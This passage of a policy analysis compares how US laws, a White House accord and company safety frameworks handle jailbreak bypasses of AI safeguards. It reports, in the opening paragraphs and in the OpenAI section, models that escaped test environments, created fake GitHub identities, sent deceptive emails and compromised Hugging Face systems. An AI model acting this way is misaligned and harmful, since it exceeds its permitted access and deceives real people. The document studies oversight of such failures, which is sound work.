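The institute also tests models with safeguards removed. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Nolan notes that the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

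Nobody had bypassed a safeguard in these tests, so the actions would not receive a CJS grade. But such tests show what a model can do without a safeguard, which is roughly the most that a complete bypass could expose. If the institute gave the protected model the same tasks, with and without a reported bypass, it could measure how much of that ability the bypass unlocked. It would still have to test other available models to calculate the capability gain.

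The July evaluations also show that testing needs controls. Researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets, and the institute began building network restrictions and real-time monitoring. A government that demands early access to dangerous models takes on some responsibility for containing them.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

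- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

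None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, mentions bypasses. The closest provision is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. That mainly concerns models acting against their developers' intentions, whereas in a bypass a user deliberately gets the model to misbehave.

An auditor who checks whether cyber controls work might test the safeguards and find bypasses. The auditor would report them to the company's board committee, but the accord does not require anyone to tell the government or the public.

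The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set a January date for board reviews. A roadmap for technical controls, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, is due by the end of the year, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. That roadmap and the January standards would be natural places to require companies to grade and repair bypasses.

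Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Public deadlines still make failure easier to see. By January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, although it will be harder to learn what the auditor found.

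### Must a developer report a bypass that has harmed nobody?

Binding laws in California, New York and the EU focus on serious incidents, but a bypass is usually a weakness that someone finds before an incident occurs. The table uses the same test for the laws and the voluntary arrangements.

| Rule or promise | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer has to report | Does a harmless bypass count? |
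|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | No, though a severe one may require a company to update its risk report |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Nothing about bypasses | No |
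| August framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lutnick's letter | A condition for Anthropic | Malicious activity | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's commitments | Voluntary, perhaps backed by the letter | Significant bypasses and misuse | Yes, if Anthropic considers it significant |
| September accord | Voluntary | Problems go to the company's board | Not to the government |

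SB 53, formally California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. One category does not require injury, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, not when a user deceives the model.

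A harmful bypass might still fall outside the law. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a bypass to write an exploit and then directed the attack personally might do enormous damage without triggering a report under that category.

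New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 was broader because it counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered a severe bypass that nobody had yet exploited. Later amendments removed this wording, the most relevant to bypasses, and brought the definition close to California's, though New York's reporting deadline is shorter.

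The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This threshold is much lower than California's. A single death after an attack on a hospital could qualify, but a bypass that a researcher reported before anyone used it would not.

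The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, deals with bypasses more directly. It requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Companies that sign must also update the risk report they give EU regulators if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. A universal bypass of a model's biological safeguards could plausibly do that even if nobody had misused it, but a minor bypass almost certainly would not.

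If regulators required a report of every bypass, companies with wide safety margins would send them thousands of harmless examples, and the large store of working prompts would be a tempting target for thieves. A severity scale could solve part of this problem by letting regulators require quick notice of high-graded bypasses, without the exact prompts, and only occasional totals of the rest. Regulators would first need a way to check the grades, because a developer could otherwise avoid giving notice of a bypass by grading it low.

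### What Congress might add

Several federal proposals would replace the improvised use of export law with powers written for AI. As of 4 December none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
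- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others.

These proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, a bipartisan discussion draft from early June would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

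The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see a developer's logs and test results, which would make severity grades easier to check. The act's liability rule might do less to address bypasses, since an attacker who gets a model to write ransomware intends the result. Courts would have to decide whether such help counted as an unintended action by the model.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed hazard levels in November. Officials could use them to identify which models need the strongest safeguards, but not to decide whether a particular bypass justified withdrawing one of those models.

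## How do these arrangements compare with the companies' own safety frameworks?

Leading AI developers had rules for dangerous models before the US government began improvising its own. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. By 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

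Unlike the CJS scale, which grades bypasses, these frameworks grade models. That focus is closer to the administration's view in June, when officials cared mainly about how powerful Fable 5 was. A developer can have detailed rules on which models need strong safeguards but no rule for how to respond when someone bypasses those safeguards.

### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

A developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as helping an untrained person make a chemical weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability. If a model has it, the developer has to put certain safeguards in place, usually before release, and someone in the company decides whether they are good enough.

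Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
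- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

For the first threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections or better ones. These include classifiers and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, as well as bug bounties and other testing for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks".

At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against individuals and fairly small teams. At the second, even well-funded and well-staffed groups should be unlikely to bypass a model's safeguards reliably. These standards describe how hard safeguards should be to bypass, so they do not show how serious a particular bypass is.

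Anthropic addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if others don't. It lists its own plans in a separate column. It expects to meet its recommendation for the first threshold but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy, its main public document on catastrophic risk, concerns cyberattacks. No one could have used the policy to decide how to respond to Amazon's finding. The current version, which Anthropic still listed as the newest on 2 December, took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned to the market. None of the five changes Anthropic lists for it deals with bypasses or cybersecurity. The company has extensive cyber safeguards, but it describes them elsewhere, including in the CJS draft and its commitments to the government.

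OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three areas of capability, including cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing the individual steps. The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

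OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, so some details may have changed. A breach during internal tests with reduced safeguards had prompted the changes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company's models escaped their test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had bypassed a safeguard, but the framework also governs protection against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

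Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, also starts from capability levels. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, a designated internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before a wide release.

At all three companies, insiders make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

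Anthropic has a stricter procedure for releases justified on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This argument resembles the reasoning behind a low CJS grade, because both depend on what attackers can get elsewhere. If it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. The CJS draft has no such requirement, although risk could build up gradually there in the same way.

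### What the companies promise when safeguards fail

Anthropic comes closest to a standard for failed safeguards in its recommendations on chemical and biological weapons. It wants developers to make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". By that wording, a single successful bypass need not mean that the safeguards have failed, because the technique might work only once in a hundred attempts or the developer might block it within two days. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "reliably" or "sustainably".

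It also sets no deadline for repairing a bypass. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months that must describe its safeguards and discuss how well they work. It promises an extra analysis between reports when it has a new model that is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. A bypass of an existing model, even a universal one, does not trigger this extra analysis.

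OpenAI covers incidents in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May to show how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. The part called "Critical safety incident identification and response" has sections on triage, investigation, repair and external reporting. If OpenAI uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, these procedures would usually not cover a bypass that has harmed nobody.

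The Preparedness Framework also makes it hard to tell when a bypass shows that the required safeguards are inadequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Without one, two people at OpenAI could agree on every fact about a bypass but disagree about whether the model still met the framework's requirements.

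On its website, Google DeepMind promises to look for dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" and to prepare "proactive mitigation plans" for models that reach them. These checks would catch a model that is more capable than Google had thought. They are less useful for a bypass, where the safeguards are weaker than expected but the model's capabilities haven't changed. The safety case is better suited to bypasses, since a serious one could disprove one of its claims.

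### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the frameworks with the arrangements the US government and developers have made since June. Most of the detail on both sides of the comparison concerns Anthropic, the only company the government has ordered to restrict a released model.

| | Company frameworks | Government–developer arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| What they grade | A model's capabilities, and whether its safeguards are adequate | A model's capabilities, in classified tests; no public grades for bypasses |
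| What triggers action | A model reaches a capability threshold | Officials see a security risk, which in June included a reported bypass |
| Who judges | Executives, with some oversight from the board | CAISI and the NSA test; the Commerce Secretary and other senior officials decide |
| What evidence they share | Anthropic gives full risk reports to at least 200 employees and, in some cases, outside reviewers | Anthropic promises early access to models and notice of significant bypasses |
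| What they publish | The frameworks and, at Anthropic, a list of changes and redacted risk reports | Very little; the August framework and the June test results remain private |
| Remedy | Better safeguards, limited access or a delay | The same, plus export controls that can take a model off the market |
| Speed | Months between risk reports, with no deadline for a repair | Hours to take Fable 5 offline, then 18 days to lift the controls |
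| What happens on a breach | Anthropic investigates and updates its board | Commerce can restore the controls on Anthropic; the other arrangements are mostly voluntary |

California's SB 53 adds some outside enforcement by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. But Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

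Neither column has a rule linking the severity of a bypass to a remedy. Anthropic's or the Frontier Model Forum's severity scale could supply the missing grade, but someone would still have to decide what remedy each grade requires.

### One bypass under both systems

Suppose Anthropic releases a new model, and a week later a researcher reports a way to make it write working exploits for one common type of flaw in office software. Other available models can exploit the easy examples but not the harder ones. The technique does nothing else for an attacker, and nobody appears to have used it. Anthropic confirms the report the next day. This is a narrow bypass with a moderate capability gain.

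The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it would not require Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic would very probably still block the technique, as it blocked Amazon's, which it considered less serious. The model would stay on sale during the repair. The public might learn of the bypass from the next risk report, or not at all.

OpenAI's response would depend on the model's rating. If the model had reached the High or Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI could sell it only with strong safeguards, and would have to consider whether they were still adequate. It would probably decide that they were if the bypass was narrow. Google would consider whether the bypass had undermined the safety case. All three companies would therefore probably repair the safeguard and keep the model available.

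The government's response is much harder to predict. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about "significant" bypasses. A bypass that provides a moderate capability gain should probably count, but Anthropic decides. Officials could then test the repaired safeguards and do nothing more, or they could ask Anthropic to suspend the model. Commerce could also send another letter the same day. Officials have published nothing that rules out any of these responses.

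The outcome might also depend on which company's model was bypassed. OpenAI has not publicly made the same promise to report bypasses, so officials might learn of a bypass in its models from a competitor or the press. If officials then treated the two companies differently, they might struggle to explain why, as they did in June.

The two systems differ most over whether customers might suddenly lose access to the model. Under the company frameworks, a narrow bypass is very unlikely to lead to that, which seems right in this case. The researcher kept the technique private, and the company could limit the harm by monitoring its logs for the technique while it trained a new classifier. But if criminals had obtained the technique on the third day and the repair was going to take a month, a temporary withdrawal might have been sensible, and only the government could have imposed one on a company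 that refused.

If the bypass instead produced accurate instructions for growing one dangerous virus, Anthropic's policy would apply to any model that had reached its first threshold. The model would probably still stay on sale. In its notes on a 2025 revision, Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, most likely through a universal bypass. A narrow bypass does not fit that description, although a single virus could cause a pandemic. The government would have the stronger case for intervening here, but its public arrangements since June contain no specific rule for biological bypasses.

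Several practical questions have no answer in either Anthropic's policy or its public arrangements with the government:

- How large a capability gain would justify suspending a model?
- How many days does the developer have to contain the bypass, and how many to repair it?
- Who has to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness?
- What test result would allow a suspended model to return?

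A bypass like this one calls for decisions within days, but a company's next risk report might be months away. A government's export control letter takes effect at once, but it is far too drastic for most cases.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was holding back new models because of weak safeguards, without any public order to do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive published on 30 November, set out several voluntary steps and proposals for legislation. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable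 models require".

This release pause is separate from the better-known six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. Amodei said no specific incident had caused that delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no announced end date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported it as a measure to keep safeguards in step with development.

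Amodei's reasoning follows the logic of a safety framework, in which a more capable model needs better protection. It also resembles the administration's argument in June, because Anthropic was now also requiring stronger classifiers for more powerful models. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about when to withdraw a model already in use, but they seem closer on what to require before a release.

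The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require the November pause. Since April, it has stated that Anthropic may consider pausing even when none of its specific commitments requires it, so the company appears to have used its discretion. Anthropic also argues in the policy that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The pause shows that the company will sometimes accept that risk, at least for a while.

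A pause before release also disrupts customers' work much less than the June order did, because nobody is relying on the unreleased model yet. That makes the period before release a good time to act on doubts about a classifier. But a pause doesn't address bypasses of models already on sale, and attackers can still use other companies' models.

Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was justified, because Anthropic has not published the standard its classifiers missed, how far short they fell or what result would end the pause. The same gaps made it hard to judge the government's decisions in June. Anthropic's motives are also difficult to separate. It had just become a listed company, and a delay to new products is expensive, but Commerce could still restore its controls, so a release with weak classifiers might have cost even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the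 Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious.

### Public rules that their authors can change

The main advantage of the company frameworks is that anyone can read them. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, with marked-up copies that show what changed, so outsiders can discover that the policy lacks a cyber threshold. They cannot check the White House's August framework for a similar gap. The companies' supporting documents can also be very detailed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has about 60 pages on the risk that its models might act against people's intentions, including a section on the limits of that assessment.

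Public goals can also put some pressure on a company. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding bypasses of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological classifiers from April to September, and met the goal almost three months early. This work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not cover cybersecurity.

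The main weakness is that a company can rewrite its promises when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped this unilateral commitment, and Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors with a model that can automate AI research.

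OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it could release a high-risk model after taking suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Revisions can also improve a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes are harder to classify. Since July, Anthropic has guaranteed at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff, access to the fully unredacted reports, because some of the contents are highly sensitive and the company has grown. The board has to approve every revision, but nobody outside Anthropic can veto one.

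Officials can change their minds too. They gave several different reasons for the June order, and Commerce may restore the controls whenever "circumstances change". Readers can compare versions of a company's policy, but much of the government's reasoning remains private. A revised public rule is still far more useful than a secret one to a developer deciding whether a product is safe to launch.

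Government involvement is more valuable for testing. A company that wants to sell a model has an obvious reason to accept its own fix, and a US official says CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back to do more work in June. The company frameworks provide less independent scrutiny. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the trust asks for one. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's April update improved the framework, but it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

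Anthropic has started to close this gap without the government. Johnson reports that it has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with that much access could check a severity grade or a repair far better than an outside researcher could. However, they have this access at Anthropic's invitation, and they cannot order the company to withdraw a model.

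That power is the government's other advantage, and the June case shows both why it might be necessary and how officials can misuse it. They acted against one company, during a political dispute with it, on evidence they did not publish. A safety framework would not have stopped them, but if Anthropic's policy had contained a clear rule for cyber bypasses, Anthropic could at least have pointed to a standard it had adopted before the argument began.

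### Companies with weak frameworks or none

A safety framework doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. xAI, the developer of Grok, and Google DeepMind were both among the twelve companies on METR's list, but in FAR.AI's July tests their models' safeguards took far fewer resources to bypass than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. An outside test such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a useful check because it measures how the safeguards perform rather than what the company has promised.

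Two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were not on METR's 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks, though either may have published one since. Both release open-weight models, and a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so any framework of theirs would have to rely mainly on measures taken before release rather than on quick responses to bypasses.

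Companies with weak safeguards also affect what more careful companies have to do. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections for its most capable models, and to delay until it does, if there is strong evidence that all developers of such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. A single careless competitor is therefore enough to keep the commitment from applying. The CJS scale has a similar weakness, because one badly protected model can lower the capability gain from bypassing the safeguards on every other model.

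The government's current arrangements don't solve this problem either. The September accord covers six American companies, the August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and a US export order cannot make a Chinese developer improve its safeguards. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the overall risks from AI very small would probably require international coordination. Lifland is writing mainly about superintelligent AI, but the point also applies to bypasses, because attackers can use models from any country.

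In the US, both Anthropic and OpenAI now want public authorities to do more of what the companies do voluntarily under their own frameworks. OpenAI asked in October for consistent rules and for public institutions that can test models before release. Ortutay reports that Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Amodei would also let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A federal body, apparently CAISI under a new name, could decide when a pause was justified.

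In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies that comply with such a law should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A hospital might then be able to sue a developer that had known for weeks about the bypass used to attack the hospital. That would give companies a reason to fix bypasses quickly even if regulators never set a deadline.

A law based on capability thresholds would make the rules more equal, but it would not settle how to respond to bypasses, because finding a bypass does not change a model's capabilities. Lawmakers would need a separate rule for when a failed safeguard reopens the decision to allow the model on the market.
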